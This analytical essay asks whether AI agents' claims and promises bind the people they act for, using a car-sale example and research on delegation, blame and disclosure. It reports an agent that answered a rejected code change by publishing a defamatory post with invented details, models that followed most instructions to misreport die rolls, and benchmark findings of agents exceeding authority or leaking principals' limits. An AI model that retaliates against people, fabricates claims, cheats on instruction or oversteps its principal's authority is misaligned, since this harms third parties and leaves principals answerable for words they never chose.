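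The argument starts from the idea that statements, like promises, create directed duties. Whoever tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you that this is true. On the proxy account, when a company's assistant tells you this, the company owes you its truth. But the company may not answer for everything the assistant says. Amazon answers for wrong deliveries, racist remarks, and a device that still gets things wrong after its year of learning. Löhr thinks it doesn't answer for an ordinary mistake the device makes while learning, because making mistakes is part of how a learning product works and no engineer controlled or could have predicted that one. Even if the device proves defective, Amazon has broken a promise about the device, which is different from telling you something false about the bank. So nobody owes the listener an answer for that statement.

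Löhr supports this with three examples, some stronger than others. In one, Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining. The owner seems to have no complaint against Amazon, but unlike Ben, he has already read in a manual that he shouldn't rely on the device yet. In effect, Amazon has declined to give him an assurance.

In another, the owner tells Alexa to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong and explain that Alexa is still learning. The failure is annoying, but it is more like a timer not going off than a person breaking her word.

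The remaining example is harder to dismiss. Alexa promises to buy a new Amazon product as soon as it comes out, but then fails to. When the owner asks Amazon why, the company can check whether the program is working properly, but it has no access to the reason for the failure.

One reply is that a principal can accept responsibility in advance for words it hasn't foreseen. Philip Morris did so when it let its spokesperson decide what to say about the safety of smoking. People who guarantee a friend's loan do something similar, since they agree to owe money if the friend doesn't repay it. Amazon could tell customers to treat any promise from Alexa to buy something as a promise from Amazon. If Alexa then failed to buy it, Amazon would owe the customer the purchase, or something in its place, even if no engineer could have predicted the failure. Löhr's point about control explains why it would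 be unfair to resent the engineer, but a principal can owe something without being to blame.

This doesn't fully answer him. Amazon could apologise and send the product but still be unable to explain why Alexa forgot, whereas a shop could at least ask a human assistant about an odd promise. Someone must also have accepted the responsibility. Löhr says that passing a new law to fill a responsibility gap acknowledges that the gap existed. The same is true when a company undertakes to accept responsibility. His argument doesn't rule out proxies for unpredictable systems, but it shows that owning or selling such a system isn't enough to make everything it says count as your words.

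Löhr goes further. If no human stands behind these statements, he says, we must either extend responsibility to the chatbots themselves, which he prefers, or accept that they don't speak, which would leave us with no language for what they do. The second option seems easier to accept than he suggests. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left, and this causes no confusion about who is to blame for a wrong turning. Williams and Bayne's "proto-assertions" offer another way to describe such output without making the machine responsible. Löhr's preferred option would also do little for the owner who missed the new product, since Alexa couldn't buy it without Amazon.

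### Sending text that nobody wrote

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts with the person who sends the text rather than the company that sells the system, which is where Löhr starts. TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking behind words as well as the words, so someone who shares a language model's text as if a person had written it is "making me interact with nothing".

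Like Maitra and Nolan, TsviBT expects people to stake their reputations on what they claim and, like Moran, expects them to answer questions about it. Readers also want to trace claims to their source. In the essay's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on what Eve told them, David has only one witness, not the two he thought he had. TsviBT says generated text consists of glosses on a supposed consensus, with no source that anyone could question.

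All of this holds whether or not machines can think. TsviBT writes that even if language models turned out to be genuine minds, their text would still not be "your testimony". So even if the critics in the previous debate are wrong and Ana's agent can give its own word, the agent's word doesn't count as Ana's.

But a press officer's sentences also come from another mind, and they count as the minister's. A commenter on the essay agrees that passing off generated text as one's own is bad manners, partly because the sender takes responsibility for words they may not have read closely. The commenter adds that nearly the same would apply to someone who hired a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, but that this rarely caused trouble because ghostwriters cost so much more.

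TsviBT concedes that the objection applies less the more a person rewrites the text, and insists that nobody may escape criticism for a false claim by saying afterwards that a model wrote it. But if the sender is still open to criticism, she staked something by sending the text. That supports a rule against sending what you wouldn't stand behind better than it supports the claim in the essay's title that the text is no testimony at all.

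How much the missing writer matters depends on the subject. Another commenter imagines two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, and anyone can check it. The other contains Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model had written both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. Ben's questions fall in between. He can look up part of the car's accident history, but only Ana can say why she is selling it. Even if she authorises the agent to answer that question for her, the answer has to come from her.

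### Conditions for proxy speech

The agent's words might count as Ana's if she authorised it to speak on the subject, knew what it said, could defend the claim, or endorsed it later. Authorisation matters most because it can cover words nobody foresaw, but it must fit both the topic and the kind of act, such as describing or promising.

An agent's words can count as its principal's even if the principal doesn't know what the agent said, as the example of the sleeping principal shows. The principal doesn't need to be able to defend the words either, since people often make claims they can't defend, and their listeners rightly hold them to those claims. Ana's ability to defend a claim matters earlier, when she decides what to let the agent talk about, much as it matters to whether a person is fit to vouch for a machine. If the agent spoke without authority, Ana can endorse its words later,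 but they count as hers only from the moment she does.

| Degree of delegation | Did Ana authorise the words? | Does she know them? | Can she defend them? | Are they hers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes on her exact words | Yes | Yes | As well as any speaker | Yes |
| Agent drafts, she approves | Yes, by approving | Only if she reads them | Only where she knows the facts | Yes |
| Agent follows standing instructions | On the subjects covered | Usually not | Only where she knows the facts | Within the instructions |
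| Agent pursues a goal | Only what the goal plainly requires | No | Only where she knows the facts | Mostly only if she endorses them |

When the agent passes on Ana's exact words, it hardly counts as a proxy. Green and Michel would group the message with letters and voice recordings, which preserve a person's words for someone to receive later.

When an agent drafts messages for approval, the hard case is a principal who taps "approve" without reading, like a manager who signs letters unread. The recipient may still treat the letter as the manager's, because signatures would be useless if they bound only people who had read carefully. If Ana approves a sentence about a new timing belt and knows nothing about the belt, the claim is still hers, and she was careless to make it.

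An agent's standing instructions determine whether it is a bad spokesperson or a rogue. Suppose Ana's agent tells Ben that the car she is selling has "never been in an accident." If Ana told the agent to answer questions about the car's condition, the claim counts as hers, however the agent arrived at it. If she told it only to negotiate the price, the agent went rogue. Ben can't tell which happened because he can't see the instructions, and courts have their own rules about what a listener in his position may assume.

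Giving an agent only a goal authorises very little. Heyneman's request for a speaking slot at Davos hardly gave his agent permission to agree to an expensive sponsorship, and the software operator's goal was even further from authorising a personal attack on a maintainer. If every such message were treated as the principal's own, people would end up responsible for claims they never asserted, which is one of the dangers Sparrow and Flenady warn of. But if the operator finds the attack online and leaves it there, his silence may count as endorsement on Ludwig's account.

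The same goes for Ana if she gave the agent only a goal. Suppose Ben writes on Wednesday to thank her for holding the car, and she reads his message and says nothing. Then she has taken on the promise, and she breaks it when she sells the car on Thursday. If she first hears of the promise on Friday, she can endorse it only after it has become impossible to keep. The statement about the accident is different. If she knows what happened to the car, she can never honestly endorse the statement and can only tell Ben that it is false.

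## Which obligations and remedies does the listener lose?

If Ana had written both messages herself, Ben could have gone back to her when they proved unreliable. He could have asked her to justify her claim that the car had never been in an accident, correct it, and explain how she came to make it, and he could have demanded an apology. On Thursday he could have insisted that she keep the car for him, or released her from having to. If she treated him badly, he could have warned other buyers about her.

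A person needs a certain standing to make demands like these. In *Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert gives the example of Marta and José, who are out walking together. For Gilbert, saying that Marta has the standing to demand that José keep walking is the same as saying that she may rebuke him for stopping and that he has an obligation to her to go on. So if nobody owes Ben anything, he has nobody to rebuke. A review of Gilbert's book *Rights and Demands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that she agrees with John Skorupski that "demanding is already a form of enforcement". Losing it matters most when the sum is too small to take to court, because many buyers of cheap cars will never use any other form of enforcement.

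When the agent wrote the messages, the fate of each demand depends largely on whether Ana had authorised it to say such things.

| Ben's demand | If Ana authorised the agent | If she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the claim | Ana owes them, but may have none | Ana owes none, because the claim is not hers |
| A correction | Ana owes it | Ana owes it once she learns of the claim |
| An explanation of where the claim came from | Only the agent's records might supply it | Only the agent's records might supply it |
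| An apology | Ana owes one for the claim | Ana owes one only if she was careless with the agent |
| Performance, or a say in whether to release her | Ana owes it | Nobody owes it |
| A mark against a reputation | Ana's, and perhaps the product's | The product's, and Ana's if she was careless |

### After a false statement

A speaker can acquire duties to a listener without meaning to. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines someone whose friend is filling a coach for an anti-war march. He hasn't finally decided to go, but he predicts that he will and says it would be reasonable to keep him a seat. Although he has promised nothing, he must not mislead his friend, must have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and must warn her if it turns out to be wrong. Owens thinks anyone who tells people things that matter to them takes on the same duties. Someone who makes wild claims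 to an openly disbelieving audience can wrong more trusting people who overhear him, even though he never meant to take on duties to them.

The comparison with Ana is imperfect, because she never made the claim about the accident. But the man with the wild claims is at fault because he should have realised that someone might believe him. Anyone who lets software answer strangers' questions about a car should likewise realise that they might believe its answers. At the very least, Ana can't leave Ben believing the claim once she knows the software made it.

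The agent may even make corrections easier. Once somebody notices the mistake, an agent that keeps its messages can find every buyer who received the false claim and write to all of them within a minute, whereas Ana might remember only two or three.

A person's grounds for a claim are usually also why she made it, so she can give the same answer whether she is asked to justify the claim or to explain why she made it. These questions need separate answers when an agent makes the claim. Ana can check the car's papers and show Ben whether it has been in an accident, but neither of them will learn from this why the agent wrote what it did. The agent may have misread a service record, copied a phrase from similar listings, or said whatever would protect the price. If Ben asks, it will probably give a plausible story, which also needs checking. The manufacturer may not know either, as Löhr observed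 of Alexa.

The explanation would help Ben decide what else to doubt. If the agent misread one line of a service record, he should recheck whatever else it took from that record, but if it invented the claim to get a better price, he should doubt everything it told him.

The listener also has less reason to feel betrayed by an AI agent than by a person. An article in The Conversation compares Roxy, who agrees to water a neighbour's prizewinning tulips and carelessly lets them die, with an automatic sprinkler that fails to come on. The neighbour may rightly feel betrayed by Roxy but only disappointed by the sprinkler. With the sprinkler, the neighbour avoids betrayal but loses a remedy, because only Roxy can try to make amends.

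### Can Ana promise without knowing it?

Owens thinks that promises, unlike statements, can't be made by accident. A person who lets slip what she intends to do can acquire some responsibilities without realizing it, but to promise, she must intend to take on an obligation and communicate that intention.

The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah disagreed. He held that people make a valid promise whenever others can reasonably take their behavior as a sign that they intend to bind themselves. Owens replies with a case from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man believes he is at a wedding rehearsal, with an old flame standing in for his fiancée, but the ceremony is real. He has given every outward sign of binding himself to the old flame, yet surely he needn't give up marrying his fiancée the next day. Owens adds that this is especially obvious if the man wasn't negligent.

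Ana is like the groom in that Ben received all the outward signs of a promise she never meant to make. But she may well have been negligent, because she gave software the means to write to strangers and didn't check what it wrote. Atiyah's test would favour Ben if setting up the agent counts as the relevant behaviour. Even so, negligence more naturally creates a duty to put things right than a duty to hand over the car.

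Other theories of promising mostly reach the same result as Owens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes T. M. Scanlon's view that the duty to keep a promise comes from the expectations it creates. Scanlon requires the speaker to lead the listener intentionally to expect something, knowing that the listener wants to be assured of it. Ana didn't intentionally lead Ben to expect anything, and she didn't know that he wanted assurance. For Gilbert, a promise is a joint commitment, which forms when both people openly express their readiness for it and both know that they have. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 161* quotes Gilbert as saying that "each party is answerable to all parties" for violating such a commitment. Since Ana expressed no readiness, she isn't answerable to Ben for selling the car, and he wouldn't have been answerable to her if he had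 failed to turn up on Friday.

John Rawls treats promising as a social practice whose rules determine which words count as a promise. He also requires the speaker to say them voluntarily and deliberately, so Ana still hasn't promised. But people could change the rules of the practice. They might come to treat any reservation by a seller's agent as the seller's own, and sellers who knew this would deliberately take on the risk of being bound when they switched an agent on.

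Ana's position is different if she had told the agent to reserve the car for up to three days for any serious buyer. She then meant to bind herself to somebody, though she didn't yet know whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Hallie Liberto's cases in which the person receiving a promise was absent or not yet specified when the obligation arose. Liberto argues that these people can accept the promise afterwards. If Liberto is right, Ana could owe Ben the car on Wednesday without having heard of him, because she had earlier chosen to let such promises bind her. This seems compatible with Owens's requirement if an intention formed in advance is enough.

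Ana might instead instruct the agent to end every message with "This does not commit the seller." Owens's account implies that this would work for the reservation but not for the accident. A speaker can say that she has decided to come to the march, and even that it makes sense to rely on this, while adding that she isn't promising. That leaves her free to change her mind. But if she makes a factual claim and adds "don't count on it", she either puzzles her listener or partly takes the claim back. So a notice can prevent a promise, but it can't cancel the duty to take care over a factual claim without weakening the claim.

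### Why money is not the same as the car

Suppose Ben has bought a £40 train ticket to collect the car on Friday, and on Thursday another buyer offers Ana £300 more than he did. If Ana has promised him the car, she has to ask him to release her. He can refuse, agree for nothing, or agree if she gives him half the extra money. If she owes him only compensation, she can sell the car without his agreement and send him £40 afterwards.

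Owens thinks this power to decide is what promises are for. People often want authority over what someone else does for its own sake, not only because it helps them plan. A promisor who kept the right to give a warning or pay compensation instead of keeping the promise would not have granted that authority. Molina (2020), in *Promises, Rights, and Deontic Control*, likewise argues that the promisee gains a full range of control over the promisor's obligation. Lon Fuller and William Perdue, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued that courts in practice award damages in proportion to the harm caused by relying on a promise. Such damages would compensate Ben for the train ticket, and perhaps for another car he turned down, but not for losing the power to decide.

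Owens also argues that promises do more than make the future predictable. Imagine a friend who is happy to drive you home but hates anyone having a hold over him. If you insist on a promise, he may resent it so much that he becomes less likely to turn up, and you both know this. If he promises anyway, he is still obliged to drive you. The obligation can't come from the promise making you more confident, because it made you less confident. By the same reasoning, an agent that predicted Ana's behaviour with 99% accuracy would give Ben a better idea of what she will do than most promises would, but it would still give him no authority over the car.

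A buyer may not want this authority much. Owens accepts that people use individual promises for many purposes, and Ben may mainly want to know whether to get on the train. A warning on Thursday would have served that purpose almost as well as the promise. Ana would have owed him a warning even if the message had only been her prediction, like the one about the march. She didn't send one because she didn't know there was anyone to warn. The agent had a record of what it had told Ben, so it could have warned him if it had learned of the sale.

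An agent's authority to make a promise matters more when the promise is personal. A patient whose brother has promised to sit with her after an operation would probably not think a paid companion just as good, even a more attentive one. If the brother's agent made the promise without his knowledge, she has lost something a companion can't replace.

### Apology, thanks and condolence

People have long had help with these messages. Ambassadors deliver condolences for their governments, relatives send thank-you cards on behalf of a grieving family, and shops sell cards with printed messages of sympathy. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, though mostly hostile to machine-made language, gives a reason for accepting such help. A bishop who signs a letter drafted by his secretary is fully responsible for it despite having made almost no effort, while a scholar may spend years on an anonymous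 pamphlet that nobody takes responsibility for. If responsibility doesn't depend on effort, Ana's apology to Ben isn't empty merely because it was written with software.

The essay also explains that the bishop can sign the letter only because he can read it and judge whether it is true. Similarly, Ana can't apologise to Ben for the wasted journey unless she knows he made it. She also can't thank someone for a favour she hasn't noticed, or offer condolences on a death she hasn't heard about. An agent that finds the word "funeral" in a friend's email and sends its sympathy shows only that it recognised the word.

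This makes these acts harder to delegate than factual statements. If the agent correctly tells Ben that the timing belt is new, the information is equally useful whether or not Ana knows about the belt. But suppose a widow receives a condolence letter from an old friend. She might not mind learning that AI helped to phrase it, but if she learns that her friend doesn't know her husband has died, the letter is worth almost nothing to her. So a person can delegate the wording of such a message far more safely than the decision to send it.

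Commercial apologies are a partial exception. Passengers who receive a standard letter about a late train don't assume that anyone at the railway felt bad about it. They want the company to admit the delay and refund their fare, and an agent with access to the payment system can do both. Ben might likewise be satisfied if the agent admitted its mistake and Ana paid for his ticket. But he is dealing with an individual, and if she had told the agent to hide the accident, he could fairly want to hear from her.

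Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, connects apology with forgiveness. When someone breaks a promise, guilt is normally fitting, and she can then ask the person she wronged to forgive her. If an agent sends "I'm so sorry" on Ana's behalf without her knowledge, Ben may forgive her without her having felt guilty or asked for forgiveness. When he finds out, he will probably wish he could take his forgiveness back.

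### An agent whose owner nobody could find

Ben at least knows that the car is Ana's. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer in the attack that Yao recounts, didn't know whose agent it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer who looks after matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes how an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code in February 2026. He rejected it because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, with some invented details. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, gives the same sequence of events and notes that the agent answered the rejection with a link to its post.

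Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a retraction. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, and no company controlled it. He wrote that whoever set it up was responsible in theory, but that finding out whose computer it ran on was impossible. He publicly asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested that readers who weren't sure whether the agent was theirs check what their AI had been doing.

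According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator's explanation was partial. Shambaugh reports that the operator had told the agent to blog often and usually answered its questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not know why the agent had written it. The agent's personality file included instructions not to stand down and to call things out. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of those lines had appeared.

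The operator has not released the agent's full records, so nobody can check any of this against them. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The public evidence shows that the attack appeared and that for days nobody could find a person behind it, but not who decided to publish it.

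The other remedies did little better. The agent apologised in the code discussion and in a new post, but it left the attack online and continued to propose changes to other projects. Shambaugh thinks the operator's own apology was half-hearted. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack. Even if leaving the post up amounted to endorsing it, the operator was answerable only in principle, because nobody knew who they were. Any damage to reputation fell on an invented name that its owner could drop.

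Later readers may be worse off than Shambaugh, who knew what had happened. He expected a person who found the post to be confused, but to look into it or ask him. He was less sure about an employer's AI system, which might read the post while assessing a job application and report that he was a bigot. He also found that an Ars Technica article about the affair contained quotations fabricated by AI, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew it. A news site's editor can withdraw a false article, but Shambaugh could not identify anyone with the power to withdraw the agent's post.

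The same thing can happen less noticeably with a car. If Ben resells Ana's car two years later and tells the buyer it has never been in an accident, he may sincerely add that the previous owner told him so. The buyer can go back to Ben, and Ben can go back to Ana, but she says she never told him anything. By then the app may have deleted the messages, leaving no way to trace the claim even though everyone in the chain has been honest.

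### When principals lose too

Ana also takes a risk by giving her agent the power to make promises. Suppose it reserves the car until Friday for Ben, and then for Cara. If Ana authorised such reservations, she owes them both the same car and will wrong one of them whatever she does. Owens gives the example of someone who knowingly borrows more than he can repay, and who ought to feel guilty towards whichever lender he lets down. Some philosophers think only people who are at fault can get into this position, but Owens argues that a conscientious person can too. Ana might be an example, if she had good reason to think the agent checked for earlier reservations.

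Sellers who write their own messages may also suffer. The Theopolis Institute essay applies the old rule that bad money drives out good when both circulate at the same face value. Readers can't tell whether anyone stands behind a given sentence, so they trust all of them less. The essay contains no measurements, and a seller can still phone the buyer or show the car in person. But a buyer misled by two agents has some reason to doubt the next typed assurance, even if it comes from an honest owner.

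When both sides use agents, it can be unclear whether anyone has agreed to anything. Suppose Ben has an agent too, and it received the message about Friday. A promise, unlike an assurance, needs the listener's acceptance, and Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the listener must be free to reject it. Ben can't reject an offer he hasn't heard about. Ingrid Albrecht argues that one person can sometimes accept a promise for another, as parents do when they promise their small children a good education. But this works because the parents are already responsible for the children. An agent has no such responsibility for Ben, so it can accept for him only with his permission.

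If Ana and Ben both gave their agents permission, the agents' deal can bind them as a deal between two solicitors binds their clients. If neither did, there is a complete written record of an agreement that neither of them made. The same problem arises when an agent releases someone from a promise. Ben might have told his agent only to find a car, but separately learned of the reservation and decided he wanted Ana's. If his agent finds a cheaper car on Thursday and tells Ana's agent that she is free to sell, Ben will arrive on Friday to find that his agent has given up his claim. Ana will have done nothing wrong, and Ben's complaint will be about software he chose.

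### What an agent can add

How much Ben loses depends on what the agent replaces. Suppose Ana has had a stroke and understands buyers' questions but needs ten minutes to type a sentence. Without an agent, she might sell to the first dealer who called, but with one she can answer twenty people in an evening. An agent may also help someone who speaks little English or is too anxious to bargain. Ben still loses something compared with a direct conversation, but he can deal with a seller he might otherwise never have heard from.

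The people who benefit most from an agent may also find it hardest to supervise. If Ana takes ten minutes to type a sentence, correcting forty drafts is hardly easier than writing forty messages. So she is likely to rely on standing instructions, and buyers may hold her to claims she had no realistic chance to review. Asking her to approve only promises and statements about damage would protect her and her buyers without giving her more work than she could manage.

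Listeners also gain a little freedom. Ben can ask an agent four times whether the car has been in an accident, and doubt the answer each time, without insulting anyone. If he did the same to Ana, she might reasonably take offence.

An agent can also help people make demands of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nick Leonard's argument that we owe it to small children and people with severe cognitive limitations to keep our promises to them, even when they can't form the expectations that some theories of promising require. Someone with advanced dementia may not remember that a care company promised a visit every morning. An agent could notice that nobody came on Tuesday and ask the company why. The company would owe the explanation to the patient, who could not have asked for it alone.

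## How do people and AI agents behave when the AI does the talking?

To claim that her car has never been in an accident when she knows it has, Ana has to write the lie herself. If she tells an agent to get the best price it can, the agent may write the lie for her. Researchers have run experiments with people in Ana's position and in Ben's, and have also tested the agents.

### Telling a machine to cheat

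*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Each participant privately saw the results of ten die rolls, reported each one and earned the reported number in US cents. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

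| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine with rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine with examples | Chose past reports for it to learn from, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

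In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly each method makes people ask for a lie. Writing the rule "if it's a two, report a six" spells out the cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine and can avoid thinking of herself as a liar.

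Only the 15% of people who chose full accuracy counted as honest. The dial had seven settings, and a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 85% wanted the machine to cheat as much as it could. The main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead.

A third study tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct current agents. When 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. The study found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

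Human agents were much less likely than AI agents to cheat when told to. The researchers paid another 975 people to act as agents and follow participants' instructions. In this study and a later one about tax, these people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly refuse, but the other three models still mostly cheated. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the participant's instructions reduced cheating the most.

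All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. The die-roll task also has no listener who relies on the report. The tax study came a little closer to real harm, because participants who under-reported their earnings took money from the Red Cross. Machines complied about 60% of the time, less than in the die-roll task but still more than people did. Participants asked machines to declare 83% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

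If Ana tells her agent, "When buyers ask about accidents, say there was one in 2022", she is writing a rule. Telling it "Get me £8,000" is more like setting the dial. So the less a principal says about the wording, the easier it may be to accept a dishonest result. Nickel suggested that speakers take care because a listener may challenge them later. The die-roll results suggest that having to put a falsehood into words also restrains speakers, before anyone can complain. A seller who gives her agent only a goal loses that restraint, and the agent may not refuse as a human assistant might.

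Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent by looking at its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This complicates schemes that give each agent a public record, because a record of false claims would warn buyers but might also attract sellers who want a dishonest agent.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. But players decide how much to give, not whether to tell the truth, so the game is less like Ana's situation than the dice task is. The same paper cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing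 with a person. Ana may therefore have a complaint too, since Ben might invent a rival offer more readily when haggling with her agent than with her.

### Who gets the blame

When a conversation goes badly, people may blame each other less if an AI is involved. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, tested this before chatbots were in wide use. They had 113 students at an American university text with a partner to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. Some students used WhatsApp. Others used Google Allo, a since-discontinued app that suggested short replies they could tap to send. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script that led to either agreement or deadlock. Afterwards, the students divided 100 points of responsibility for the outcome.

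After a deadlock, students who used WhatsApp gave their partner an average of 83.5 points, while those who used Allo gave only 64. Students in the two groups gave themselves about the same share, 16.5 and 20 points. Allo users gave the remaining 16 or so points to the AI, although a few who blamed it heavily raised that average. After an agreement, students gave the AI almost no credit. The paper's title borrows a phrase that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used for people, such as pilots, who take the blame when an automated system fails. In this study, the AI took blame that would otherwise have fallen on a person.

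The partner never actually used a suggested reply. The students couldn't have known this, and the software did play some part in the conversation, because they saw suggestions on their own screens. But they were still excusing someone for messages that no AI had written, so their judgements show how people assign blame, not who was responsible. Ben might likewise be easier on Ana because she used an agent, even if she had dictated the lie to it word for word.

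The experiment has other limits. Excluding some conversations left only 24 students in each of the two deadlock groups. Only the Allo students could assign points to an AI, so part of the difference may come from giving them a third option. The two groups also used different apps, which may have affected how they talked.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, a later paper by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, suggests a reason for the effect. In two studies, a total of 399 people read about imagined situations and judged the sender of a message. The researchers found that readers learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. If so, the sender should get less credit when such a message is kind and less blame when it is unkind. In the lifeboat experiment, the students may have been unsure how far the unhelpful messages reflected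 the partner's own attitude.

This matters most for personal messages such as apologies. If Ben sees from a label that AI helped write Ana's apology, he may wonder whether she has thought about his wasted journey at all.

The label may matter less between people who know each other well. A reader of an imagined scenario has only one message to judge by, whereas someone who gets a condolence letter from an old friend has known him for decades. But Ben has never met Ana, so his position is much closer to that of the people in these studies. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, also found that readers mark down text when they learn that AI wrote it or helped write it.

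### What honesty about AI costs

Telling Ben that an AI is involved is an obvious way to deal fairly with him, but disclosure can reduce trust. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. People who admitted using AI consistently lost trust, even among participants who were comfortable with technology.

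*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the University of Arizona's account of the research, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

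Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's output needs a person to vouch for it. If they are right, it is surprising that human review didn't restore participants' trust, since a reviewer may be vouching for the output. One possible reason is that "a human reviewed this" is easy to write and leaves out what the human checked. The blogger Glessmer (2025) reports a similar result from a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues. People rated the AI's more accurate answers at least as highly as doctors' answers, but they trusted answers more when these were labelled as a doctor's. Labelling an answer as the work of a doctor assisted by AI brought no significant improvement.

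Glessmer also quotes a more surprising finding from the 13 experiments. People sometimes trust a person who admits using AI less than they trust an AI that does the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion about who did what, which seems reasonable. Ben can ask how reliable the machine is if he knows that it wrote the whole message, but when Ana says only that she "used AI", he doesn't know whether she checked the claim about accidents or just the spelling.

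In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons behind the loss of trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment with imagined situations and repeated it. When people disclosed AI use, others saw their way of working as less typical, then saw them as less committed to the work, and then saw the work as less authentic. The researchers' definition of authenticity includes whether the work still reflects the person's own judgement and accountability, so people seem to care whether somebody is accountable for the work. But the experiments measured impressions. They didn't test whether people who had used AI would respond to a complaint.

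A loss of trust is sometimes justified. If Ben trusted a message because he thought Ana had written it, he should trust it differently, and perhaps less, once he learns that an agent wrote it.

Worryingly, Ana may have an incentive to hide her use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust in a person falls most when someone else exposes their use of AI. Suppose exposure would reduce trust in Ana twice as much as admitting it would. She would then keep more trust, on average, by staying quiet unless the chance of exposure was more than one in two. For a private seller who exchanges a dozen messages with a stranger, the chance is probably far lower. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common.

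The timing of disclosure also matters. In *Disclosure Dilemma*, people read four public health messages on subjects such as antibiotics and preventing skin cancer. Those who found out late that AI had written the messages thought worse of the source than those who knew from the start. But early disclosure harmed learning. A health agency may therefore have to choose between protecting its reputation and getting its advice across.

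The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, yet about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred it. With just 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure. People may reasonably prefer more detail because it helps them decide when to be wary.

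### How faithfully do agents represent people?

Even if Ana gives honest instructions and tells Ben about the agent, the agent may not do what she asked. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test of how well AI agents serve the people they negotiate for. It uses five duties from the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The test contains 1,764 scenarios, including refund claims, private sales and disputes over hospital bills. In each one, the agent has up to ten turns to negotiate with the other side and can privately ask questions of the person it represents.

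In an invented example, Ana lets her agent accept £7,600 or more for her car without asking her. It must consult her about any offer between £7,000 and £7,600, and must never go below £7,000. If it agrees to £6,900, it breaches the duty of loyalty. If it accepts £7,300 without asking, it exceeds its authority. If it writes "The lowest she'll take is £7,000", it reveals her secret limit, whatever the final price. A program detects these violations by comparing the agreement with the instructions and searching the agent's messages for the limit and for planted private details, such as a diagnosis or a licence number.

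| Duty | What the program looks for | How often it found it, across models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | An agreement worse than the principal's current limit | 1–26% of negotiations |
| Authority | Accepting an offer, or sharing a protected document, without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2–80% |
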